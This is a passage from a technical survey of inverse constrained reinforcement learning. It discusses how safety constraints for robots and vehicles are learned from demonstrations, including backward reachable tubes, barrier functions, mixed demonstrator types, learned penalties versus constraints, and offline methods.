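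| Limit | Method | Error in the limit | Reward compared with demonstrator | Cost compared with demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Game, round 1 | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Position | Game, round 10 | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position | Adapted from Chou and colleagues | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Speed | Game, round 1 | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed | Game, round 10 | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
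| Speed | Adapted from Chou and colleagues | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

After ten rounds, the game's estimates of both limits were almost exact. On the speed limit, the adapted method was about as inaccurate as the first round of the game, which suggests that the game's accuracy comes from repeating the rounds. The adapted method follows that of Chou and colleagues only loosely. Searching the space of 1,000-step trajectories was infeasible, so Kim and colleagues trained a policy to find better trajectories, and they replaced the integer program with a regression.

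When the demonstrators' actions included random noise, the game no longer recovered the exact limits. But the agents earned more than the noisy demonstrators and were just as safe, as the theorem predicts.

The multi-task test uses a maze with walls that an agent can walk through at a cost of 1 per step. The ten tasks have different goals along the right-hand side, and the agents never interacted with the true maze costs. A network trained on one task learned walls that don't exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. The network trained on all ten approximately recovered the maze, and agents using it matched the demonstrators' reward and safety after a single round.

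Kim and colleagues also trained a separate network for each task and combined the ten networks by averaging their costs or taking the highest, and both results were poor. The small grid shows why. The constraint learned from the first task alone forbids row 3, the one learned from the second forbids row 1, and taking the highest cost forbids both. Pooling the data helps because a visit to a state in one task is evidence against a ban suggested by another.

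Learning from several tasks takes more computation because every round trains a policy for every task. Adding tasks also doesn't help a cost function express rules about order. Cho and colleagues compared the multi-task method with ILCL on rules of this kind.

### A car that can no longer stop

Even with ideal demonstrations of many tasks, the learned constraint may differ from the rule the demonstrators had in mind. Suppose a driver's only rule is not to hit a wall, and there is no room to swerve. A car travelling at speed v with maximum deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop.

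| Speed | Stopping distance, braking at 8 m/s² | Stopping distance, braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6 m | 13 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 56 m | 113 m |

With the stronger brakes, a car 20 metres from the wall at 20 m/s has not broken the rule, but it is certain to. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses braking to make the same distinction between satisfying a constraint now and being able to keep satisfying it. In control theory, the states in which the car has hit the wall form the failure set. The backward reachable tube contains the failure set and every state from which failure is unavoidable.

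A safe driver never enters the tube, because failure is unavoidable from inside it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best policies for avoiding the failure set are therefore exactly the best policies for avoiding the whole tube. We can't determine from safe demonstrations alone which of the two the driver was avoiding.

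They then show that an idealised learner returns the tube. The learner starts with an unconstrained agent that has an entropy bonus and so visits every state at least occasionally. The best classifier for telling the agent's states from the demonstrator's gives each state the score

log(share of the agent's time spent there / share of the demonstrator's time spent there).

The demonstrator spends no time in the tube, so the score there is infinite. If the demonstrator visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally, the score is finite everywhere else, and the tube is exactly the set of states with infinite scores.

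The proof needs demonstrations that cover every safe state, which no real data set does. Qadri and colleagues point out that demonstrations of several tasks come closer to full coverage. The proof also assumes worst-case disturbances, such as gusts of wind. A state belongs to the tube if the worst possible gust would cause a crash, but a demonstrator in ordinary wind may pass through that state unharmed, and the learner would count it as safe.

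Scobee and Sastry's greedy search already includes a limited form of this result, because when it bans a cell it also bans the actions that are certain to end there. This adds very little on a grid where a walker can stop at any moment. Qadri and colleagues argue that tests on such agile systems have made it seem that the methods recover the failure set itself.

Their experiment used a simulated car that steers around a circular obstacle of radius 1. An agile version could change its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5, and a sluggish version by up to 0.7. They trained a demonstrator for each of about 200 pairs of start and goal, learned a constraint for each car with the multi-task game, and computed the true tube on a grid of eight million cells. The sluggish car had the larger tube, and both learned constraints resembled the tube for their own car. They attribute the remaining errors to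 parts of the state space that the demonstrators rarely visited. More tasks would have helped, but each one required training a policy, which limited how many they could use. The evidence comes from a single three-dimensional system, where the true tube could be computed for comparison.

### Transfer to stronger or weaker brakes

For the same car, it doesn't matter that the constraint covers the whole tube, because a safe driver avoids the extra states anyway. Excluding them from the start can also speed up policy training. Applying the constraint to another vehicle causes problems, because the tube depends on the vehicle's brakes as well as on the wall.

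A constraint learned from drivers with weak brakes makes a car with strong brakes stay 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, although 25 metres would be enough. The car is safe but too cautious, and if its task starts at that speed within those 50 metres, no policy satisfies the constraint. Recording more drivers with weak brakes wouldn't fix this, because their data would only confirm the limit.

In the other direction, a constraint learned from a car with strong brakes rules out no safe behaviour for a weaker car that trains under it. The weaker car learns to brake earlier, because otherwise it would end up in the banned region. If its own tube contains the stronger car's, any plan that keeps it out of its own tube also keeps it out of the smaller one. For example, a car that keeps the 50 metres it needs at 20 m/s never comes within 25 metres at that speed. Qadri and colleagues assume this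 containment, and they agree with the conclusion where the original car is so agile that its tube is just the failure set. Where the original car is only moderately agile, they argue that the weaker car becomes too cautious, but that doesn't follow from their assumption.

To recover the failure set, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that all the constraints ban. With two cars that differ only in their brakes, this returns the constraint of the car with the stronger brakes. The approach helps more when the vehicles have different strengths, such as one that stops quickly and one that turns sharply. They also suggest basing constraints on features that don't depend on the vehicle, as researchers often do when they learn rewards.

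### Labels for a control barrier function

A set that includes the states from which failure is certain is what some safety systems need. A control barrier function B is positive in states where a system can stay safe and negative elsewhere. For the braking car, B could be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. At each moment the system may use only controls u for which

rate of change of B under u + α · B ≥ 0,

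with α a positive constant in the simplest case. B may therefore fall quickly while it is large but must level off before it reaches zero. A safety filter lets an ordinary controller drive and replaces its command with the nearest permitted one when necessary.

Training a neural network to be a barrier function requires examples of safe and unsafe states, which are hard to label if nobody can define the failure set. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai get the labels from a learned constraint. They assume known dynamics, a controller that does the task without regard to safety, and safe demonstrations that otherwise follow this controller. Their algorithm filters the controller through the barrier function and compares the result with the demonstrations to update the constraint. It then uses the constraint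 to label states that the unfiltered controller visits, and trains the barrier function on those labels. The filtered controller replaces the policy in the game, so the method needs no reinforcement learning.

They compared the result with a barrier function trained on true labels and with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. The table gives the collision rate and then the share of runs that reached the goal.

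| System | ROCBF | Labels from the learned constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0%; 9.8% | 0%; 80.6% | 0%; 86.2% |
| Pendulum | 5.0%; 95.0% | 0.2%; 99.8% | 0.6%; 99.4% |
| Car | 69.3%; 6.4% | 1.8%; 97.6% | 0.3%; 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 75.0%; 0% | 17.1%; 77.2% | 1.5%; 98.0% |

Yang and Sibai's description of their method as comparable to training on true labels fits the first three systems, but on the quadrotor its collision rate was more than ten times as high. Part of the gap comes from a shortcut, which is to train the barrier function only once, at the end, and search a coarse grid of controls until then. Without the shortcut, training took about 25% longer and the collision rate fell to 9.3%.

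The method also depends on a threshold for the learned constraint's value, above which a state is treated as unsafe. Yang and Sibai used thresholds from 0.3 to 0.6 for different systems and found the results very sensitive to them. They suggest trying several values on validation data, but a designer who can't define the failure set would also struggle to count collisions in that data.

Moving such a filter to a vehicle with weaker brakes is dangerous, unlike retraining a policy under the same constraint. The filter checks only the current moment and intervenes near the edge of the safe set. At 20 m/s, a filter built for strong brakes may not intervene until the car is about 25 metres from the wall, which is too late for a car that needs 50 metres to stop.

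### Demonstrators who follow different rules

In the multi-task game, a cell counts as safe for everyone if any demonstrator crosses it. This fails if the demonstrators have different constraints. For example, a lorry driver may have to keep 40 metres from the vehicle ahead while a car driver needs only 20, so pooling their recordings would let lorries follow at 20 metres.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, sort unlabelled demonstrations by agent type while learning a separate feasibility function φ for each type. A neural network estimates how often each type visits each state-action pair, and the algorithm assigns each demonstration to the type under which the whole demonstration is most probable. It then updates each type's φ with the neural ICRL gradient, trains a policy for each type, and sorts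 the demonstrations again.

Classifying whole recordings matters because different types behave alike most of the time. If every step of a drive is only 5% more probable for a lorry than for a car, a single step is very weak evidence, but the product over 200 steps favours the lorry by about 17,000 to one. When Qiao and colleagues classified single steps instead, their agents often failed to reach the goal on a small grid.

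They also tested the method on four simulated robots. For each robot, one type is barred from a region on the left and the other from a region on the right. The table gives the violation rates for both types.

| Robot | Neural ICRL | Separate constraints |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100%; 50% | 0%; 0% |
| Ant | 0%; 67% | 0%; 0% |
| Swimmer | 79%; 100% | 55%; 28% |
| Walker | 100%; 100% | 31%; 25% |

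Neural ICRL learns one constraint and one way of running, which can't suit both types of agent. Learning a separate constraint for each type solved the problem on HalfCheetah and Ant but left many violations in the other two environments. The sorting of recordings by type is fairly robust to early mistakes. When Qiao and colleagues gave 20% of the recordings random wrong labels in the first round, the final results hardly changed. In a preliminary test with highway traffic, agents of one type kept at least 20 metres from other cars, and agents of the other type mostly kept at least 40, matching the two limits in the demonstrations.

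Shah and colleagues make the opposite assumption in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. Their grass-lovers and rock-lovers share one constraint and differ only in their rewards. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first computes the probability that each recording came from each type. If grass-lovers take a route 30% of the time and rock-lovers take it 5% of the time, and the two types are equally common, there is an 86% probability that a recording of that route came from a grass-lover. The algorithm then updates each type's reward, weighting the recordings by these probabilities, and uses all the recordings together in the greedy search for bans.

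Demonstrations from one type can reveal a constraint that applies to every type. Suppose a water tile would lie on 40% of rock-lovers' routes but only 2% of grass-lovers' routes, and nobody steps on it. The grass-lovers' avoidance of the tile is almost no evidence of a ban, but with equal numbers of both types, adding the ban still improves the average log-likelihood by 0.27, well above the threshold of 0.05 that Shah and colleagues used in their 50-run test. The designer has to choose the number of types in advance. Shah and colleagues warn that too few types would force different preferences into one distorted reward, and too many would split one type in two.

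The two assumptions can explain the same recordings. If half of the drivers keep 20 metres away and half keep 40, Qiao and colleagues' method would infer two limits, while Shah and colleagues' method would infer at most one limit and a group of drivers who prefer more space. The difference matters for a new agent in a hurry, which could come closer than 40 metres if that distance is only a preference, but not if it is a limit. Demonstrations of a more urgent task could help decide between the two assumptions, because drivers who only prefer 40 metres would then sometimes come closer.

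## Whether a learned penalty can replace a learned constraint

In the policy step of ICRL, the agent trains on the reward minus a penalty, which is the learned cost c multiplied by λ. Training adjusts λ until the agent satisfies the constraint. We could instead learn the penalty directly, without the multiplier. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for this, and their agents did at least as well as those of neural ICRL on the five benchmark robots. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, agree that the penalty is easier to learn, but show that an agent trained with it can become unsafe when the reward changes.

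### Three nested optimisations

For a single task, the game that Kim and colleagues set up is

max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π, of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc),

where J(π, f) is the expected total of f under policy π, and π_E is the demonstrator's policy. The innermost level trains a policy for a fixed penalty. The middle level changes the size of the penalty until the agent obeys the current constraint. The outer level changes c, raising the cost of what the agent does and the demonstrator doesn't.

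Each level relies on the levels inside it, so errors spread. Suppose the lower bridge is worth 1 more than the upper one, and the current c puts a cost of 0.1 on it. The multiplier λ must then exceed 10 to keep the agent off the lower bridge. If the constraint step raises that cost to 0.5, a multiplier just above 2 would be enough, but λ is still about 10. A mistaken cost of 0.02 on a harmless cell then produces a penalty of 0.2 instead of 0.04, and the agent may avoid the cell. If λ has not come down by the next constraint step, that step compares the demonstrations with an agent that is too cautious.

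With a soft constraint, the multiplier may never converge. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. The agent can't stay at the base for two steps in a row, and it must pass through the base to change regions. The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability at every step, which divides the agent's time equally among the three places.

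Here each region's multiplier acts as a bonus for being in that region. As in the two-bridge example with a soft budget, no fixed values make the best policy the only optimal one. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the base every second step. If the larger multiplier is above 1, the agent stays in that multiplier's region forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy scores the same.

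During training the multipliers rise and fall, and the agent switches between extreme policies. It meets the limits on average over training, but no single policy has to. In one run by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the policy took about 8,000 rollouts to switch after a multiplier crossed 1. An ICRL algorithm that ends its policy step at an arbitrary moment could therefore compare the demonstrations with one of these extremes. To address the switching, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the multipliers to the policy as part of its state and keep updating them after training.

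The limits in the robot benchmark are all hard, which avoids this problem, so its results tell us little about multipliers that never settle.

### Absorbing the multiplier

The multiplier λ only rescales the cost c. If the set of available cost functions contains every positive multiple of each function, learning c and λ separately gains nothing over learning their product. Hugessen and colleagues prove this for any convex cone, a set closed under addition and under multiplication by non-negative numbers.

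The proof compares the three-level game with a two-level one:

max over c, min over π, of J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c).

Setting λ to 1 in the three-level game gives the two-level game, so the three-level game's value is at least as large. Conversely, for any c and λ in the three-level game, the product λc is also in the set, so using λc as the cost in the two-level game gives the same value. The two values are therefore equal. The two-level game is inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known.

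The cost 1 − φ does not meet the condition because it never exceeds 1, so without a multiplier it could not deter an agent that gains 10 by breaking the rule. The cost −log φ meets the condition because it can take any non-negative value, and multiplying it by λ is the same as replacing φ with φ^λ. The GAIL-Constraint baseline trains its agent on r + log φ, so it was already a two-level method. Hugessen and colleagues describe it as a basic version of their approach.

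They also prove that a solution of the ordinary inverse reinforcement learning game solves the ICRL game, but this result requires the set of costs to include negative ones, which act as bonuses. A bonus of 1.5 for the upper bridge explains a detour as well as a penalty of 1.5 on the lower one does, but if a third route opens, the bonus gives a new agent no reason to prefer that route to the lower bridge. Hugessen and colleagues therefore push the learned cost towards positive values in practice.

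Soft constraints pose a more serious problem. Hugessen and colleagues write that, given the optimal multiplier, we can solve a constrained problem exactly by solving the penalised one. The monitoring example contradicts this, because at the optimal multipliers every policy is equally good in the penalised problem. Adding an entropy bonus fixes this by making the best policy unique. Suppose the lower bridge is worth 1 more than the upper one, demonstrators cross it in 20% of runs because of a soft limit, and β is 10. An agent with an entropy bonus and a penalty of 1.14 then also crosses it in 20% of runs. The penalty reproduces the demonstrators' behaviour in the environment where it was learned, but may not do so in another.

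Absorbing the multiplier also removes a guarantee, because Kim and colleagues' regret bounds require a bounded set of cost functions and a cone is unbounded. Hugessen and colleagues reply that methods based on deep networks usually don't satisfy the conditions for those bounds anyway.

### Changes that make the penalty easier to train

Hugessen and colleagues started with a plain version, IRL-Base, which clips the network's output to between 0 and 20 and rescales the reward by its running mean and variance. Clipping breaks the cone assumption and can stall learning, because small changes to the network don't affect the clipped output when the raw output is outside that range. Their full version, IRL-Plus, makes three changes.

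The first replaces clipping with a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and shrinks negative ones, and adds a penalty on the squared cost of demonstrated state-action pairs. That cost should be zero if the demonstrators are safe. Neural ICRL's regulariser also covers the agent's own trajectories, but this penalty covers only the demonstrations, so the cost can grow elsewhere.

The second change in IRL-Plus is to train two critics, networks that estimate the long-run results of an action. One estimates the task reward and the other the learned cost, and the policy is trained on the difference between the two. The cost changes constantly during training but the reward does not, so only the cost critic has to keep adjusting to a new target. ICRL methods with a multiplier often have two critics already, which might have given them an advantage in earlier comparisons.

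The third change resets the last layer of the cost critic at regular intervals. Networks tend to adapt poorly after long training on early data, and early in training the agent mostly learns to ignore the constraint, because the reward is available from the start but the cost isn't.

### Results on the five robots

Hugessen and colleagues trained each version for 5 million steps with five random seeds on HalfCheetah, Ant, Walker, Swimmer and the pendulum. They reran neural ICRL and GAIL-Constraint with the benchmark's own code and settings. To combine results across the robots, they divided each feasible reward by the demonstrator's reward. They compared the methods on the mean, the median, the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) and the average shortfall from the demonstrator.

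IRL-Base broke the limits less often than neural ICRL, significantly so on three of the four statistics. Its feasible reward was also generally higher, but not always significantly. IRL-Plus earned significantly more reward than neural ICRL on all four statistics and had significantly fewer violations on three. It also outperformed GAIL-Constraint on nearly every measure except the median.

The results for single robots are less clear. On three of the five, at least one version of the penalty method got significantly higher reward than neural ICRL at a similar violation rate. On the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped for both reward and violations. Every method's results varied a great deal between seeds.

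Most of the improvement from IRL-Base to IRL-Plus came from replacing clipping with the squared-cost penalty, especially on Walker. Adding separate critics alone slightly lowered the reward, and adding resets alone slightly raised the violation rate. Adding both gave a small gain, which fits the idea that only the cost critic needs resets.

The theorem shows that the two games have the same value, so the penalty method's advantage must come from training, which differed between the two methods. The penalty method used soft actor-critic (SAC), which maximises reward plus entropy and reuses stored experience. The benchmark's neural ICRL uses PPO, which learns only from fresh experience. To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the multiplier, Hugessen and colleagues also tried neural ICRL with SAC. They tested six combinations of learning rates for 3 million steps each, and none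 worked consistently across the robots.

That failure may mean that three levels are harder to train than two, as Hugessen and colleagues argue, or that their SAC version of neural ICRL needed more work. Kim and colleagues got a similar three-level method to work with SAC, but they added several aids, including steps in which the agent directly copies the demonstrator. Hugessen and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning can compete with ICRL, not that it is always better.

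The penalty method needed less tuning. Hugessen and colleagues adjusted only the cost network's learning rate, choosing between two values for each robot, while the benchmark's methods use many robot-specific settings.

### Demonstrations that break the rule

Earlier tests had suggested that a multiplier makes ICRL more robust to bad demonstrations. Hugessen and colleagues checked this on HalfCheetah with data sets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. GAIL-Constraint earned no feasible reward in any case. IRL-Plus and neural ICRL both had violation rates near zero. IRL-Plus earned more feasible reward than neural ICRL in all three cases, but the difference was significant only at 20%.

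So the multiplier is not protecting the method from bad demonstrations, at least on this robot. The near-zero violation rates are still surprising, because a method that copied the 80% data set would break the rule most of the time. HalfCheetah may be a special case because it can run forwards or backwards, and an agent that settles on running forwards never reaches the forbidden zone, whatever share of the demonstrators did. A robot whose best route runs along the edge of the forbidden region would be a harder test.

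### How many samples each version needs

Yue and colleagues call the penalty version "inverse reward correction" and compare how much data the two versions need. Each sample is a simulator query about any chosen state and action, and it returns a next state and an action that the demonstrator would take in the chosen state. Because many penalties or costs can explain the same demonstrator, the comparison uses the set of all suitable functions. The error in the estimated set is the largest distance from a function in either the estimated or the true set to the nearest function in the other.

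A penalty is suitable if the demonstrator's actions are the best ones under the corrected reward. For costs, the conditions come from Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*:

- An action the demonstrator takes has the same long-run cost as the demonstrator's policy in that state.
- An action the demonstrator never takes, although it would earn more, has a higher long-run cost.
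- An action the demonstrator never takes, and which would earn no more, has no higher long-run cost.

The last condition prevents unnecessary bans, because a poor route that nobody takes gets no extra cost. The conditions apply to hard constraints, and to soft ones only if the demonstrator never randomises. To use them, an algorithm has to estimate the reward advantage of every action, meaning how much more or less it would earn than the demonstrator's behaviour. According to Yue and colleagues, this estimate is what makes the constraint version need more samples. Leaving out logarithmic factors, enough samples are

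penalty version: 4γ² · R² · S · A / ((1 − γ)⁴ · ε²)

constraint version: γ² · σ² · S · A / ((1 − γ)⁶ · ε²).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, R is the largest reward, and ε is the accepted error. The bounds differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². This factor is 10,000 at γ = 0.99 and about 11 at γ = 0.7, the value used in the paper's grid experiments.

The number σ widens the gap. It grows with the largest reward and cost, and as the smallest non-zero reward advantage shrinks, since a slightly better action is hard to tell from a slightly worse one. If the largest reward and cost are both 1, σ multiplies the gap at γ = 0.99 by about 12 when the smallest advantage is 1, and by about 1,200 when it is 0.1.

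Both formulas are upper bounds, so they give a number of samples that is enough but may be more than necessary. A sharper analysis might lower the bound for the constraint version. Proving that this version needs more data would require a lower bound for it that exceeds the upper bound for the penalty version. Yue and colleagues write that ICRL requires more training samples, but their proofs don't establish this.

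Lower bounds exist for related problems. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) describes one for inferring a reward, with an algorithm that matches it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves one for training an agent that must strictly meet a known limit. The algorithm has to estimate the agent's cost to within ε · (1 − γ) · slack, where the slack is how far the safest policy stays below the limit. With γ = 0.99 and a slack of 0.5, this is 200 times finer than the target error ε. Constraints can thus make learning harder, but this result doesn't cover hard constraints, because a limit of zero leaves no slack.

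### When the reward changes

The transfer example in Yue and colleagues' paper resembles the one with the two bridges, where a penalty no longer deterred the agent once the safe route lost value. An unsafe path is worth 2, a safe path is worth 1, and the demonstrator takes the safe one. Any penalty above 1 on the unsafe path explains this choice. If the method learns a penalty of 1.5, and in a new environment the unsafe path is worth 2.5 and the safe one 0.5, the unsafe path is still worth 1 after the penalty, so the agent takes it.

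| Setting | Unsafe path | Safe path | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old environment, no penalty | 2 | 1 | unsafe |
| Old environment, penalty 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | safe |
| New environment, penalty 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | unsafe |
| New environment, penalty 1.5 with a multiplier of 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | safe |
| New environment, ban | forbidden | 0.5 | safe |

A penalty of 3 would also have kept the agent safe in the new environment, and it fits the old demonstrations just as well, but training tends to stop at a smaller value. Once the penalty is large enough for the agent to take the safe path, the agent behaves like the demonstrator, so the data give no reason to increase the penalty further. The size of a learned penalty therefore mostly reflects how much extra reward the forbidden behaviour offered in the old environment, and is a poor guide to how dangerous that behaviour is.

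Changing only the units of the reward can cause the same failure. In a second example, Yue and colleagues use a grid two cells wide and five high, with a reward of 10 at the goal, a forbidden cell on the direct route and γ = 0.7. With a penalty of 3 on the forbidden cell, going straight up from the cell just below it is worth 1.9 and turning aside is worth 2.4, so the agent turns aside. In the new environment the goal is worth 20 and some cells have random transitions. With the same penalty, going up is now worth 6.8 and turning aside 4.0, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. Doubling the reward would have caused this even without the random transitions, because turning aside would be worth only 4.8. When the reward doubles, the smallest penalty that keeps the agent safe rises from 2.5 to 5.

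Demonstrations of several tasks would reduce the problem. If all the tasks share one penalty, it must be large enough to explain why demonstrators obeyed the constraint in the most tempting task. The agent would then be safe on new tasks that are no more tempting than that one.

Yue and colleagues prove that a learned hard constraint, by contrast, still keeps the agent out of a forbidden state-action pair after the change, provided the estimate is accurate enough. But the proof covers only pairs that are forbidden and more rewarding than the demonstrator's choice in both environments. It doesn't cover a forbidden pair that becomes more rewarding than that choice only in the new environment, as with the poor route whose cell the greedy search leaves open.

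### Four grids and a robot

Yue and colleagues tested both versions on four 7-by-7 grids with different arrangements of forbidden cells. In the old environments, the reward for reaching the goal was 1, and the agent moved at random 5% of the time. In the new ones, the reward was 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the four grids, and the agent moved at random 10% of the time.

The penalty version learned faster in the old environments, as the sample bounds suggest, but its agents entered forbidden cells in the new ones. With the learned cost functions, costs fell to zero and rewards approached the demonstrator's. This outcome was built into the design, though, because multiplying the reward by 15 without changing the penalty makes the penalty 15 times weaker relative to the reward.

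The robot test changed the environment less. Yue and colleagues learned a penalty and a constraint on HalfCheetah, then raised the reward by 10% and added random noise to the robot's observations. The penalty version reached a violation rate of zero sooner in the old environment but did not keep the agent safe in the new one, where the constraint version did better. We can't tell whether the extra reward or the noise caused the failure because both were added at once, and the experiment used three seeds. The penalty version was IRL-Base, the weaker of Hugessen and colleagues' two versions.

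Safety alone would be easy to transfer, because banning everything the demonstrator didn't do is also safe. Yue and colleagues therefore also bound how far a transferred cost function can fall short of the best reward. The bound depends on the cost function's error with the new reward under the old transitions, and on how much the transitions differ. It requires an entropy bonus and assumes that every policy visits each permitted state with some minimum frequency. The bound shows which factors matter for transfer, but its constants are too large to give a useful limit on the loss. For a grid of this size with γ = 0.7, rewards up to 1 and an entropy weight of 1, it multiplies the first error by more than a billion.

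### Refitting the multiplier

Hugessen and colleagues write that the learned function equals an ICRL cost function up to a scale factor, so a designer can use it as the cost in a constrained problem and fit a new multiplier in the new environment. They do not recommend moving the penalty there unchanged. In the fourth row of the table, the multiplier rises until the unsafe path is no longer worth taking. This happens above about 1.33, so a multiplier of 1.5 is enough.

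The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Yue and colleagues show that a fixed penalty can be unsafe after the reward changes, which simple arithmetic confirms. Their experiments don't test Hugessen and colleagues' proposal, because they add the learned penalty to the new reward without refitting anything. Hugessen and colleagues don't test it either, since all their results come from the environments where the agents learned the penalty. Transferring the same function with and without refitting would separate the effects of how a method learns the function and how a new agent uses it.

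Liu and colleagues doubt that the conversion saves any work. They argue that turning a penalty back into a cost requires the optimal multiplier, and that finding it amounts to solving the original constrained problem. This objection doesn't apply to hard constraints, because only the set of state-action pairs with non-zero cost matters, and dividing every cost by the same number leaves that set unchanged. Using the converted penalty in a new environment still requires constrained training, but so does using a constraint learned by ICRL. The penalty version avoids repeatedly fitting a multiplier during inference.

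Converting the penalty into a constraint also has practical problems. As with neural ICRL, a budget of exactly zero is impractical, because a network rarely outputs exactly zero for harmless behaviour. The designer has to allow some tolerance, which is hard to choose because the size of the penalty reflects how much extra reward the forbidden behaviour offered. Suppose one forbidden cell was worth 1 more than the demonstrators' route and another only 0.1 more, and training gave them penalties of 1.1 and 0.15. A tolerance of 0.2 would let the new agent enter the second cell, however dangerous it is.

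### Soft constraints

If some violations are acceptable, the size of a learned cost matters as well as its location. Yue and colleagues compared the penalty and constraint versions on one of their grids, with a true cost of 1 per forbidden cell and a budget of 0.015, and varied only the reward at the goal. The penalty version stayed within the budget at goal rewards of 1, 1.2 and 1.4 but exceeded it at 1.6, 1.8 and 2. The constraint version stayed within it at all six, because the budget doesn't depend on the reward.

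Discounting makes a soft budget less strict for costs incurred later. With γ = 0.7, a cost of 1 incurred after twelve steps counts as only 0.014, so an agent that waits that long can enter a forbidden cell once without exceeding a budget of 0.015.

A learned cost can also fail when the transitions change. In another of Yue and colleagues' examples, simplified here by omitting the discount, entering a certain cell has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8, so the demonstrator goes around it. Any learned cost above 0.8 explains the detour, and the method learns 0.85. In the new environment, the move into the cell succeeds only 90% of the time, so its expected cost is 0.765 under the learned cost and 0.9 under the true cost. The agent makes the move because 0.765 is within the budget, but this violates the true constraint. The learned cost has the same weakness as the penalty did when the reward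 changed, because the demonstrations show only that it must be above some minimum.

Setting the budget at the demonstrators' average cost, as Baert and colleagues do, helps with both problems. In the last example the demonstrators never enter the cell, so their average learned cost is zero, and the new agent stays out too. That is safe, but stricter than the true rule, which allows the risky move in up to 89% of runs.

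The same choice solves the problem of scale when demonstrators do use their budget. In the example with the two bridges, a penalty of 1.14 made the agent cross the lower bridge in 20% of runs, as the demonstrators did. If the lower bridge's reward advantage over the upper one rises from 1 to 1.1, an agent with the same penalty crosses it in 40% of runs, and if the advantage rises to 1.5, in 97%. A designer can instead treat the 1.14 as the cost of each crossing, set the budget to the demonstrators' average cost of 0.228 and refit the multiplier. The new agent crosses in at most 20% of runs, whatever the lower bridge is worth, and the result would be the same if training had learned 5 instead of 1.14.

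## Reducing or removing simulator runs

Dropping the multiplier simplifies ICRL, but an agent still has to train whenever the constraint changes. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* takes its settings for neural ICRL and VICRL from their original implementations. With these settings, the policy steps of neural ICRL use between 500,000 and 6 million environment steps (one action and its result) over a whole run, and those of VICRL use between 900,000 and 20 million. At 20 actions per second, a real robot would have to run continuously for about three and a half days to take 6 million steps and more than eleven days to take 20 million.

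Some methods need fewer simulator runs. Neural ICRL uses importance weights to update φ up to ten times for each agent it trains. Papadimitriou and Brown's preference-based sampler trains no agent during inference, but it needs recordings of bad behaviour.

A larger problem is that the agent has to carry out the forbidden behaviour. In the two-bridge cartoon, if a supervisor stopped the agent before every crossing of the lower bridge, neural ICRL would have no reason to reduce φ there. The method learns from violations, so one that avoids them needs another way to find out what the demonstrators could have done but didn't.

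### Reweighting recorded behaviour

*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) replaces the simulator with a second set of recordings. Its method, ICSDICE, is offline, meaning it learns from fixed data and never acts in the environment. One data set contains safe expert behaviour, and the other contains behaviour from less careful agents, some of which may have broken the rule.

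The method searches for a "superior distribution", a way of weighting the recorded steps so that their average reward exceeds the expert's. If the expert is optimal, only forbidden behaviour can achieve this. Liu and colleagues describe the objective as maximising reward under a hard constraint, with a penalty for moving far from the recorded data.

Suppose all the experts take the upper bridge, which earns a reward of 9, and the second data set contains the mixture below. If the penalty is a KL divergence with coefficient 1, the best weight for each route is proportional to e raised to its reward.

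| Route | Reward | Share of recordings | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bridge | 10 | 10% | 3.68 | 36.8% |
| Upper bridge | 9 | 40% | 1.35 | 54.1% |
| Upper bridge, wandering | 7 | 50% | 0.18 | 9.2% |

The recordings have an average reward of 8.1, below the expert's 9, but their weighted average is 9.18. All of the extra reward comes from the lower bridge, so the cost belongs there. The example weights whole runs, whereas ICSDICE weights individual steps and can therefore combine the start of one run with the end of another.

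Quan and colleagues also favour sparse constraints, which put a cost on few state-action pairs, so that the constraints transfer to new settings. They report that ICSDICE recovers constraints more accurately than other methods. Zhang and colleagues later tested it on four simulated mazes and scored how well its constraints overlapped the true forbidden regions, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE averaged 0.425, and an imitation method adapted to the same task scored 0.379.

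ICSDICE moves the risk from training to data collection, because someone has to run the less careful agents to record their behavior. Its robot tests used 50,000 expert steps and 200,000 steps from these agents. The method is most useful where such recordings already exist, for example as accident records or logs from before a rule took effect.

### Action values that mix reward and safety

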